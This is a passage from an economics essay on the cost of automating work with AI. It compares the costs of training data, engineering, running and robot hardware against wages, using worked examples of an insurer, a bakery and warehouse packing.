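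Exclusive rights would raise the cost of the copy and the tasks from $800,000 to between $3.2 million and $4 million. An insurer that wants to keep its rivals from benefiting has to pay for exclusivity, as it would if it had commissioned everything itself.

Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* argues that the field is moving from low-paid contractors to full-time specialists, because AI companies now need environments that teach whole jobs. Consistent with this, the company's job advertisement *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* offers $300,000 a year for an entry-level post. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that, by Mechanize's own description, one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure. A week at that salary costs about $5,800, well above the usual price of a task.

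Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, disputes that low-paid data work is disappearing. The robot industry supports Perrigo's view, since the Indian garment worker who wore a camera earns under 40 cents an hour. But Mechanize is probably right that such work is disappearing in software engineering, where only experts can diagnose the remaining failures.

It is unclear how much AI companies spend on this data. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions a year with vendors that specialize in coding and computer use. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a budget under discussion and the second covers only some vendors. At $1,000 a task, $1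 billion would buy a million tasks, or about 1,200 for each of the roughly 830 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks, while $50 million would buy about 60 for each. Most of the money goes to coding, so the typical occupation surely gets far fewer.

### Is it worth collecting data job by job?

Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, made the best-known case for collecting data job by job in May 2025, when Patel interviewed them for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, data on white-collar tasks was valuable enough and easy enough to collect that "we should expect to see them automated within the next five years". He thought this would hold even if developers had to teach the model each task separately. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work "provided you have enough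 of the right kinds of data", and said the expense was trivial compared with white-collar salaries.

This claim is that buying task-specific data would be worthwhile even if that data is necessary, which is close to the strong form of the claim about D/H. Its weak point is the comparison with total salaries. Office workers earn trillions of dollars a year, but each task accounts for a small part of that, and a given task may cost more to teach than it is worth even if the average task is worth much more than it costs to teach.

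Patel made a similar objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job. He described a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist whose recent work had included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thought this missed the point because each lab prepares its slides in its own way, and the lab would need one custom training process for this task and another for its next small task.

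He also supported his view by noting that AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so the companies must expect models to keep learning poorly by themselves.

One reply, which Patel raises himself, is that a company trains a model once and then serves a huge number of users, so even a model that could learn Excel on the job would waste effort relearning it for every customer. By June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he largely accepted this for common tasks. He estimated that teaching a model each skill takes hundreds of experts, but pointed out that developers can spread the cost over billions of sessions and gain far more than they spend.

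Both sides therefore expect AI companies to teach models to use pivot tables, but they disagree about classifying the dots. The dots may be a weaker example than Patel thought, because labeling them is cheap. If a biologist who earns $60 an hour takes five seconds to label a dot, 2,000 labeled dots cost about $170. Most of the expense would be paying an engineer to write the training code, check the results and connect the system to the microscope. Two weeks of this work at $100 an hour costs $8,000. Coding agents can now do much of it, so a lab might get its own classifier for a few hundred dollars. Patel's argument is stronger for tasks that a worker can't reduce to labeled examples, such as knowing which colleague to ask about an odd result.

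Bricken also suggested, as a reason for optimism, that models are still much smaller than the human brain, which has an estimated 30 trillion to 300 trillion connections, and that larger models learn from fewer demonstrations. Patel replied in June 2026 using a published scaling law, in which a model's total error includes one part due to limited size and another due to limited data. An infinitely large model would remove the first part, so it could reach the same total error with only about a tenth of the data. But Patel estimates that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than current models, so size alone can't make up the difference. This argument is convincing for training from scratch, but it applies less to a pretrained model with examples in its prompt, which already learns much faster.

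Douglas and Patel also disagree about what holds robotics back. Douglas, like Goldberg, thinks it is the shortage of recorded movement. Patel calls robotics an algorithms problem, because a person can learn to steer a robot within hours. If someone builds the better learning algorithm Patel has in mind, D will fall for every task at once.

### Evidence from freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

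A sixteenfold rise in just over a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that models need many years of training to do varied desk work. Douglas and Bricken would have predicted such a rise. But the index doesn't record how much task-specific data the developers bought, so it can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of better general models. It also favors tasks that need little inside knowledge, because clients who hire freelancers have to gather all the context a stranger needs into the brief and attached files.

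In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center, which might be enough for a firm that already hires contractors for such work.

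This result seems to support Patel, but the models' mistakes don't clearly point to missing data. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Access to Epoch's files probably wouldn't fix these problems, though demonstrations by its staff might. To find out, Epoch could test the same model with and without, say, fifty past reports that include the editors' corrections. A sharp rise in scores with the reports would mean the model had lacked task-specific data.

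The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for training because environments often use a model as the grader when no simple check exists, and a grader that can't recognize better work will reward the wrong attempts. The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on its real tasks. Reed gives a similar example from programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark.

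Models have improved more steadily at operating ordinary software. In June 2026, Patel complained that this skill lagged behind coding, partly because a website like Amazon blocks thousands of agents from practicing on it, so developers have to build copies by hand. By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes per task. As Patel expected, models that write good code can help build the copies, which should make this part of D cheaper.

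### Running costs matter less than missing information

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined a million records of businesses using Claude in August 2025. Among tasks of similar types, a 1% higher cost went with only 0.29% less use. At that rate, halving the price of a task would raise its use by about 22%. The price of running a model therefore doesn't seem to decide which desk tasks firms automate, so cheaper data could still make a difference.

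The estimate covers only tasks that businesses were already using Claude for, so it would miss any task too expensive for anyone to try. Still, given the finding, running cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most tasks in the sample.

Access to information seems to be a bigger obstacle. Businesses pay for every token the model reads, so they have a reason to supply no more than it needs. Yet across tasks, a 1% longer input went with an output only 0.38% longer. At that rate, a task with twice as much output would have about six times as much input. Models' poor handling of very long inputs may partly explain this, but Appel and colleagues conclude that access to information may limit complex uses more than the model's ability does.

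Coding came first because a company keeps its code in one central place, where a model can read all of it. A sales strategy for an important customer depends on a database, but also on what the account managers remember and what people outside the firm know. The least-used 80% of task categories made up only 10.5% of total use, partly because some tasks are rare and partly because firms can't easily gather the information that others need.

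### Data locked inside firms

A claim at the insurer may involve policy terms in one database, photographs in somebody's email and a discount that a manager agreed with a repair chain over the phone. Before a model can learn from past claims, someone has to find these pieces and match them up. The database may have two columns with identical figures, and only an employee will know whether one is a copy of the other or they measure different things that happened to agree last year. This work grows with the number of systems, so a large insurer with five old databases may pay far more for it than a small insurer with one new database.

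Gathering the records may not be enough. Reed argues that for most tasks, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of the steps, and compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He concludes that better sample efficiency can't help where there is no relevant data. He proposes deploying models in real firms, where their work would generate the missing record.

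That is a slow way to start if firms won't buy a system until it works. But desk work is easier to record than shoe repair, because a computer can capture most of the steps while the employee works as usual. Douglas raised the possibility of training on "every screen in America".

Forethought's plan to record 1,000 people in each job for four months would yield about 667,000 hours of recorded work per job. If employers paid workers a bonus of $5 an hour for permission to record them, the bonuses would cost $3.3 million per job and $2.8 billion for all 830 occupations, which a handful of AI companies could easily afford.

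The recordings might contain enough examples even for sceptics who think a model needs millions. If an adjuster handles a simple claim in ten minutes, 667,000 hours of recordings would cover four million claims. The same hours would cover fewer than 17,000 claims that each take a week, and at most a few hundred mergers that each take a year. So the plan works best for short, common tasks, unless algorithms improve as much as Forethought expects.

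Processing the recordings could cost more than making them. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so one occupation would produce 667 billion tokens and all 830 would produce about 550 trillion. He estimates that the most advanced models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens in total. Software that logged clicks, keystrokes and text instead of video would produce far fewer tokens, but it would miss a chart that the employee studied without clicking or typing.

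Recording also captures information no one agreed to share, such as customers' medical details or a complaint about a manager. Employees who know the recordings could train their replacement may refuse, or work differently while the software is running. A bonus of $5 an hour might not be nearly enough to persuade them to take part.

### Will firms share their data?

Forethought thinks firms will eventually make their data available, even though many treat it as their main advantage over competitors. Its first reason is that a model trained on one firm's data could create value across the whole economy, so an AI company could pay the firm more than it ever expected to earn in profit, perhaps in the AI company's shares.

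An insurer that expects profits of $50 million a year, and values its business at ten years of profit, would want more than $500 million for the data behind its advantage. That is more than 250 times the $2 million cost of the training project. The AI company could recover this only if the model took over claims work at many other insurers, or in other industries. Forethought makes this argument about a future in which AI is far more capable than today, and acknowledges that the gains from such a deal are currently much smaller.

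Chief executives might also refuse a good offer because they like running their own business, or hold out for more because nobody else has their data. Forethought lists both objections and seems more persuaded by a deal in which the AI company would fine-tune a model on the firm's data and let only that firm use it. The firm would keep its advantage, and the model would carry some of its employees' knowledge.

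Forethought concedes that even this could fail. The firm may not trust the AI company to keep its promise, staff may resist, the law may restrict the use of customer data, and firms run by people may be slow. It expects competition to weaken this resistance once one firm in an industry has adopted AI. That is plausible for insurers that compete on price, but less so for a hospital or tax office with no competitors.

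Companies have differed recently in their willingness to work with AI developers. Barber and Denain describe Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. They think the product companies probably help create training tasks in many of these deals. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Software makers have a lot to gain when models use their products well, while a retailer may lose customers to an agent that compares prices elsewhere. An insurer's interests are probably closer to Amazon's.

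Another problem with exclusive deals is that a single firm may generate too little data. Patel points out that the coding company Cursor trains a model on its users' behaviour, but the model learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. He knows of no system that learns different things for different customers in this way. With current methods, a model might learn to handle simple claims from one insurer's files, but for rare claims the insurer would depend on in-context learning or on paying its best adjusters for demonstrations.

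An exclusive deal also reduces H to the work of one firm. A vendor that sold the same claims system to fifty insurers could spread the $2 million cost over all of them, at $40,000 each. An insurer that insists on an exclusive system has to recover the full $2 million from its own claims department.

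## Comparing the cost with the wages it would replace

Whether the insurer can earn back its $2 million depends on the size of its claims department. Suppose an adjuster's hour costs the insurer $50, and running the software for an hour's worth of claims work costs $10. Each hour the software takes over saves $40, and the insurer breaks even after 50,000 hours. In general, automation pays when

H > F / (w − c)

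where F is the whole fixed cost, including engineering as well as data. The right-hand side is the minimum viable scale. This is the earlier condition, D/H + c < w, rearranged and with F in place of D.

Fifty thousand hours is the full-time work of five adjusters for five years, but few tasks fill a whole job. If checking garage invoices takes a tenth of an adjuster's day, the insurer would need 50 adjusters to reach that many hours in the same time. Running costs matter most when they come close to the wage. If they were $40 an hour instead of $10, the insurer would need four times as much work to break even.

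### The cost of an image-recognition system, term by term

The best-known estimate of minimum viable scale dates from January 2024. Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, calculated it for 414 tasks in American businesses that software could do by recognizing images, such as spotting defective products. They compare the pay for each task with the cost of a system that does it as well as a person. In slightly simplified notation, that cost is

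E + D + T + Σ [ (M + K × D) / (1 + d)^t + (R + K × T) / ((1 + d)(1 + g))^t ]

The sum covers the system's five years of use, from t = 0 to t = 4. It discounts later years at a rate d of 5%, because a dollar saved in four years is worth less than a dollar spent today. The cost of computing falls at a rate g of 22% a year.

E, the engineering cost of building the system, is $1,765,000, and M, the engineering cost of maintaining it, is $242,840 a year. The researchers use both figures for every task. Both come from a single project, in which six IBM engineers and four of the client's own spent six months on software that predicted numbers over time and did not involve images. IBM's engineers cost $40,000 a month each and account for over 80% of the building cost. Over five years, building and maintenance together cost about $2.87 million after discounting.

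The data cost, D, is the number of labeled images times the price of each. The researchers asked people who knew each job, about nine per task, for the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. A scaling law then converts that error rate into a number of images. Its exponent is only 0.12, so halving the errors takes more than 300 times as many images. The price of an image ranges from zero, if the firm already stores both the picture and the worker's verdict, to $31.25, if both are very expensive to record. The scaling law is least certain at high accuracy, where it matters most, because the systems it is based on were at most 95% accurate and about 40% of the tasks need more than that.

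T, the cost of computing for training, is tiny compared with the cost of the images. By the paper's formula, training on a million images costs $1.20. This is probably too low, because image models reuse each parameter many times on one picture. But even a hundred times that would be $120, while a million images at five cents each cost $50,000.

The firm retrains the system K times a year because lighting, products and suppliers change. The researchers set K at one and assume that each retraining needs as many new images as the initial training. The firm therefore buys six sets of images in five years, and retraining accounts for about four fifths of its data costs.

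R, the running cost, is 40 cents for each hour of human work replaced. The researchers consider this an upper limit because the chip they have in mind can process almost 14,000 images a second. With c so far below any wage, the minimum viable scale for these tasks is almost exactly F divided by w. A robot's running cost isn't this low, because its arms wear out and it works at roughly human speed.

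### A bakery with five bakers

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate their model with a small bakery. Bakers check by eye whether their ingredients have spoiled, which makes up about 6% of their duties. A bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, therefore spends

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400

a year on checking, or about $14,000. The researchers conclude that a camera system would cost far more than this. They don't say how big a bakery would have to be, but their figures are enough to work it out.

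The cheapest system in the paper is a "bare-bones" one, for a firm that finds an existing model already close to what it needs. Data and computing are free. The firm pays only a small engineering team, at $165,000 to set the system up and $122,840 a year to maintain it. At a 5% discount rate, five yearly payments starting now are worth 4.546 times one payment (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴). The system therefore costs

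$165,000 + 4.546 × $122,840 ≈ $723,000

An employer also pays for benefits and insurance, which the researchers account for by multiplying wages by 1.449. Each baker's checking then costs $48,000 × 1.449 × 0.06, or about $4,170 a year, and $18,970 over five years. The bakery breaks even at

$723,000 / $18,970 ≈ 38 bakers

Counting wages alone, it would need about 55. The next table uses the same method to show which costs make the system too expensive. The figure of 10,000 photographs is invented, and the example assumes the bakery replaces them once a year.

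| What the bakery pays for | Cost over five years | Bakers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only, at 25 cents each | $14,000 | 1 |
| Photographs only, at $31.25 each | $1.7 million | 91 |
| Maintenance of the bare-bones system only | $558,000 | 29 |
| The whole bare-bones system | $723,000 | 38 |
| Full engineering, with free data and computing | $2.87 million | 151 |

If every photograph needed special equipment, the cost of the data alone could rule out the system. At an ordinary price per photograph, the wages for a single baker's checking time would cover the photographs, and the obstacle would be the cost of the engineers.

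The calculation favors the system by assuming that it is as good as a baker from the first day, that the camera costs nothing, and that the bakery can turn saved minutes into money. Five bakers who each save 6% of their time free up three tenths of one job. That isn't enough to lay anyone off, so the bakery saves money only if the bakers use the time for something worth paying for or work shorter hours. However, the calculation also leaves out the benefit of the system catching spoiled cream that a tired baker would miss.

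### What single firms would automate

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American non-farm businesses. Svanberg and colleagues found that if each firm had to build its own systems, the tasks worth automating would account for only 23% of that pay. About 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one that the employer could automate at a profit.

They then changed one cost assumption at a time, for example by cutting engineering costs to a fifth, halving the price of data or never retraining. No single change raised the share above 33%. The bare-bones system raised it to 49%. Doubling the value of the system's work raised the share from 23% to 30%.

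The share rises so slowly because the work is spread across many firms. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. For some tasks in small firms, a system that cost only $1,000 would be too expensive. The researchers cite a survey in which fewer than 6% of American firms used AI-related technology but those firms had 18% of employment, as one would expect if scale matters.

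These results are evidence against the strong form of the claim, that data is the main limit on automating this work. If it were, making data free should make most of the work worth automating. In the bare-bones case, data and computing are free and engineering is cheap, yet work that accounts for about half the pay still isn't worth automating at the level of the firm. Firms do seem to need a low fixed cost per hour of work replaced, as the claim implies, but data is only part of that cost and often the smaller part.

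The paper doesn't show how much less data costs matter than engineering costs, because its low-cost case cut engineering costs by 80% but data costs by only 50%. Engineering costs are the same for every task in the model, so any difference in cost between two tasks of the same size comes from data and accuracy. Data costs could therefore still influence which task a firm automates first, even if engineering costs determine whether it automates either.

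There is also little historical evidence that counting costs improves predictions. The researchers' measures of vision work and its cost explained 10.9% of the variation in Americans' unemployment risk between 2010 and 2020, compared with 10.7% for an older index of automation risk based on job tasks.

### A stricter estimate from 2026

Some of the same researchers published a successor in March 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. In its economic model, a firm can automate part of a task rather than all or none of it. The paper also uses new experiments in place of scaling laws borrowed from other work. The team fine-tuned an image model in 80 settings, combining four levels of difficulty (from two categories to 500), five amounts of data and four model sizes.

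Adding data had little effect in the reported cases. Adding 1% more images increased the share of human work the system could replace by about 0.02% at most, while 1% more training steps increased it by up to 0.54%. But the smallest of these cases had 25,000 images, so the result is weak evidence about firms with only a few hundred.

The team also surveyed 3,778 people who knew the jobs. Respondents gave the typical error rate of workers doing a task, how often workers did it, and how often someone would be wrong by guessing, "e.g. while blindfolded". The typical error rate is a higher standard than the highest tolerable error rate, which the 2024 study used.

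These answers also determine the cost of data, which is the worker's pay for one judgment times eight, because eight people label each image so that their mistakes cancel out. Suppose an inspector who earns $24 an hour needs five seconds to judge a part. One judgment then costs 3.3 cents, and one labeled image costs about 27 cents. If the firm renews its data six times a year, it pays about 28 times the cost of one set over five years, after discounting. For a set of 10,000 images, that would be about $75,000.

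Engineering costs about $3.49 million over the same period. The team based this estimate on IBM figures raised to 2024 pay levels, which come to $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. In this example, the cost of data is about 2% of the cost of engineering.

The table shows the share of exposed pay (pay for work that image recognition could technically do) that is worth automating in each study.

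| One system serves | Svanberg and colleagues | *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* | Of which fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 23% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| A whole industry group | most of the way to 88% | 96.7% | not given |
| The whole US economy | 88% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

The later study has a stricter accuracy standard, more frequent renewals and more expensive engineers, and it counts only the part of the pay that a system saves. The drop from 23% to 10.8% therefore doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between the two studies. In the later study's results, more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing by themselves.

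Both studies find the same jump when firms share a system. Pooling work across one industry is almost enough, so a system doesn't need to serve the whole country. However, these figures mostly leave out the costs of sharing, which are why the small bakery has yet to automate.

### Why the last cases stay with people

For a single firm, most of the worthwhile automation is partial. Of the 10.8%, 8.4 points come from systems that do part of a task while a person does the rest. This is because accuracy gets increasingly expensive, while each extra percentage point of work that the system handles saves about the same amount in wages.

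In a hypothetical example, a factory will spend $2 million on visual inspection over five years. With $20,000 of data, a system can handle 90% of the parts and pass the rest to an inspector. If failures fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the data, as they roughly did in the 2024 robot experiments with varied places and objects, halving the share passed to the inspector would take four times as much data.

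| Parts left to the inspector | Data | Inspector's pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| 6% | $56,000 | $120,000 | $176,000 |
| 3% | $222,000 | $60,000 | $282,000 |
| 1% | $2 million | $20,000 | $2.02 million |

The factory does best at about 6%. Going on to 1% would cost almost $2 million in data to save $100,000 in pay.

A vendor that sells the same system to 100 such factories pays the same amount for data, but the inspectors' pay totals $200 million. Going from 6% to 1% now saves $10 million for the same $2 million of data, so the vendor keeps improving the system. This explains why full automation rises from 2.4% of exposed pay to 95.8% when one system serves the whole economy. That rise also weakens the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. By the paper's own figures, partial automation mostly happens when firms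 work alone, and it would shrink as vendors pooled the work.

Some tasks are complicated enough to be hard to automate fully, even with a system shared across an industry. Airport security screeners sort bags into a handful of categories, and shared systems could take over about 24% of their working time, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists spend about 7% of their time classifying animals into some 260 categories. For that task, the best choice is a system that saves most of the time but leaves the hard cases to the zoologist.

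To estimate how much time a partial system saves, the researchers measure how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a part can have any of 16 equally likely defects. An inspector needs the equivalent of four yes-or-no questions to identify the defect. A system that narrows the list to two leaves one question, so it saves three quarters of the inspector's time. This idea draws on psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty.

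The estimate probably overstates the savings in real work. A radiologist with a shortlist of two diagnoses still has to open and read the scan. The division of labor also depends on the system correctly identifying the cases it can't handle. If the inspector has to recheck every part to find the 6% the system got wrong, the factory saves almost nothing.

### What coding agents do to the engineering bill

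Both studies cover only image recognition, and both take their engineering costs from a project that predates coding agents, which are AI systems that write, test and revise software on their own. Writing code has since become much cheaper. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that on one coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025, a 39-fold drop.

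If the cost of setting up the bare-bones system fell 39-fold, from $165,000 to about $4,200, the bakery would break even at 30 bakers instead of 38. The improvement is so small because maintenance makes up 77% of the system's cost. Even with free set-up, a bakery with five bakers would not break even until maintenance fell to about $21,000 a year, a sixth of the paper's figure. The effect of coding agents on maintenance costs therefore matters much more than their effect on set-up costs.

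Malo and colleagues list what a firm pays when it builds its own software:

cost to build = writing + verifying + migrating + (hosting + maintenance, each month) + expected cost of failures

Agents clearly cut the cost of writing code, but the researchers say it is an open question whether they cut the other costs. In one of their cases, the open-source Craft project used agents to produce 12 applications in 12 days, imitating products such as Photoshop and Excel, with over 2.6 million lines of code. But the project's own plans rate the applications a median of 50% ready for real work.

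*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) suggests a more modest gain in ordinary engineering. It followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Those who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they otherwise would have. If engineering costs fell in proportion, the bakery would need 31 bakers, not counting the cost of the agents.

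That figure is probably too low for today's agents. The study ended months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the study measures only the extra gain from the new ones. They also still decided what to build and reviewed the results. On the other hand, more merged changes don't always mean more useful software.

Verifying code seems to have become more expensive as writing it became cheaper. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes monitoring data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output.

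*Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) describes how Servera Bondroit, an architect at Microsoft, spent weeks on the requirements for a housing application and then had a group of agents build it. After five days the agents had completed 47 issues and the automatic checks were passing, but he couldn't sign in.

Their follow-up experiment is more encouraging about maintenance. Agents built a small Python program through ten successive features, and only one of 315 runs ended with something broken that had worked before. The agents' main failures were features they never built properly and mistakes in the rules about who may change what. Having agents tidy the code after each feature used roughly twice as many credits as building the features alone, and it didn't demonstrably make the next change cheaper. The program was small, and a system that reads live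 data from a bakery or an insurer can fail in more ways.

Cheaper engineering removes the cost that made most vision tasks too expensive to automate, so data becomes a larger share of the remaining cost, which supports the claim about data. But if maintenance and verification costs fall more slowly than the cost of writing code, they will replace engineering as the main obstacle for small firms, and cheap data still won't be enough to make automation worthwhile.

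### Who pays for the long tail

The long tail of tasks includes work that many people do in small amounts, such as checking flour, and work that hardly anyone does. Whether a machine takes over such a task depends largely on who pays the fixed cost.

A bakery can't afford the system on its own, as the calculation showed, but more firms are trying to build their own software. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses, cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The survey didn't check whether the replacements worked or how much money they saved. In the American national accounts, software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share of packaged software rose. Those accounts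 value in-house software by what developers are paid, so the figure wouldn't rise if a firm's staff built twice as much for the same salaries.

A software vendor can serve a whole trade. If s is what one bakery saves over five years, and i is what it costs the vendor to sell to that bakery and install the system, the vendor breaks even at

n = F / (s − i)

customers. A bakery with five bakers saves about $95,000, counting benefits. At the full engineering cost of $2.87 million, with free data and $10,000 to win and equip each customer, the vendor needs 34 bakeries. That isn't many. But if each customer costs $60,000, the vendor needs 82, and above $95,000 no number is enough. The cost per site therefore plays the same part for a vendor as the running cost plays for a single firm.

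Selling can be expensive too. Svanberg and colleagues cite closing rates as low as 20% for business software, so a vendor might have to pitch to 170 bakeries to win 34. They doubt that any vendor would capture more than a fraction of its market. One system also may not suit every customer. A model that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound images, although the occupational database lists both under one task.

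Firms can't pool data costs when only one of them has the task. One manufacturer in the researchers' case studies wanted software to recognize its proprietary parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No other firm makes those parts, so the manufacturer has to pay for all the data itself. It can share most of the cost only by using a general model, whose developer has already spread the cost of pretraining over millions of unrelated users.

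In 2024 the same researchers thought general models were unlikely to displace specialized ones entirely, partly because firms don't share their images and partly because progress was slowing. The second reason now looks weak because general models have since improved so much. The first still holds to some extent, but the manufacturer could now give a general model photographs of its parts catalog and ask it to find the match, without training anything.

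For the bakery, suppose setting up a general model with a phone camera costs $3,000 and using it costs $100 a month. Over five years that comes to about $8,500, which is less than the bakery would pay one baker for time spent checking. These prices are invented, but the system would still be worth buying if they doubled.

The bakery would still need to know whether the model works. By the 3/r rule used for robotaxis, the model would have to catch 300 spoiled batches without a miss before the bakery could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100. A bakery with five bakers may take years to see that many. A vendor could collect them from hundreds of bakeries in a few weeks and sell every customer a system it had already tested.

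## Three jobs worked through

Hand packing, shoe repair and sorting the dots on one laboratory's microscope slides differ greatly in how much work the fixed costs can be spread over. The estimates below use the same calculation for all three, covering five years without discounting.

### What a robot costs

Agility Robotics, an American company, has published an unusually full price list for Digit, a humanoid robot that carries plastic totes in warehouses. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) summarises the prices, which come from a filing with the US securities regulator. A buyer pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which comes to $400,000 over the five years Agility expects a Digit to last. Renting one for five years costs $535,000.

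The purchase price looks realistic, since an investor in Agility recently bought five of its Digit robots for about $210,000 each (Sankar, 2026, *Agility Robotics*). Digit doesn't pack cartons or mend shoes, so its price stands in here for the price of a two-armed robot that could.

Some published figures are much lower. PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026) puts the cheapest humanoids at around $19,000. A study by the consultancy Roland Berger arrived at $2 an hour. Minevich (2026) points out in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* that this covers energy, software and maintenance but not the robot itself.

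For both packing and shoe repair, data costs $133 per usable hour, the teleoperation price worked out earlier. Pay is the mean wage from the Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplied by 1.449 to include benefits, which gives $26.15 an hour for packers and $27.28 for shoe workers. An engineer is assumed to spend one day, at $100 an hour, on each operation the robot learns in either job.

### Hand packing

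Packing a carton involves many separate skills, such as opening the box, padding it and smoothing down the label. If shoe repair has 200 distinct operations, scaling by the number of tasks O*NET lists for each job gives about 90 for packing. Both counts are assumptions.

Suppose the robot works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, and packs a carton a minute, as fast as a person. It fails on 1% of cartons, each failure costs $2, and one attendant looks after ten robots. The table gives the cost per robot, first for a warehouse that buys ten robots and pays for all the data itself, then for a vendor with 1,000 robots.

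| Cost per robot over five years | Ten robots, 100 hours of data per operation | Ten robots, one hour | Ten robots, five minutes | 1,000 robots, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | $119,700 | $1,200 | $100 | $1,200 |
| Engineering (assumed) | $7,200 | $7,200 | $7,200 | $70 |
| Robot (Agility) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Software and maintenance (Agility) | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
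| Site set-up (Agility) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Supervision (assumed) | $52,300 | $52,300 | $52,300 | $52,300 |
| Failures (assumed) | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $603,200 | $484,700 | $483,600 | $477,600 |
| Pay replaced | $523,100 | $523,100 | $523,100 | $523,100 |

The robot is the largest cost in every column, but data makes the difference between profit and loss in the first, where the warehouse loses about $80,000 on each robot. The warehouse would need 28 robots to recover the cost of 100 hours of data per operation, but only two if one hour were enough. For a vendor with 1,000 robots, data adds little to the cost of each one. Those robots would do the work of about 2,000 packers, less than 0.4% of the occupation.

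The next table starts from the vendor's case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Result per robot over five years |
|---|---|
| None | gain of $46,000 |
| One hour of data per operation instead of 100 | gain of $47,000 |
| Median wage ($17.44) instead of the mean ($18.05) | gain of $30,000 |
| Robot costs $80,000 | gain of $166,000 |
| 4% of cartons fail | loss of $26,000 |
| Robot lasts three years | loss of $61,000 |
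| Warehouse rents the robot | loss of $89,000 |
| One shift a day | loss of $178,000 |
| Robot works at half a person's speed | loss of $204,000 |

The median wage is from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 53-7064.00*. Cutting the data needed by 99% is worth about $1,000 per robot, while changes in hours and speed each alter the result by more than $200,000.

Agility's comparison also depends on how many hours the robot runs. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, calculates that a rented Digit costs about $51 an hour on a single 40-hour shift and $17 on two ten-hour shifts, six days a week. It has to run about 68 hours a week to match a worker's cost of $30.50 an hour with benefits. A purchased robot on the assumptions above needs about 69 hours, because packers earn less than Agility's example worker and the table includes supervision and failures.

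There is little public evidence on speed. Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves per hour, and JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If the same is true of packing, the robot would lose money however cheap the data became.

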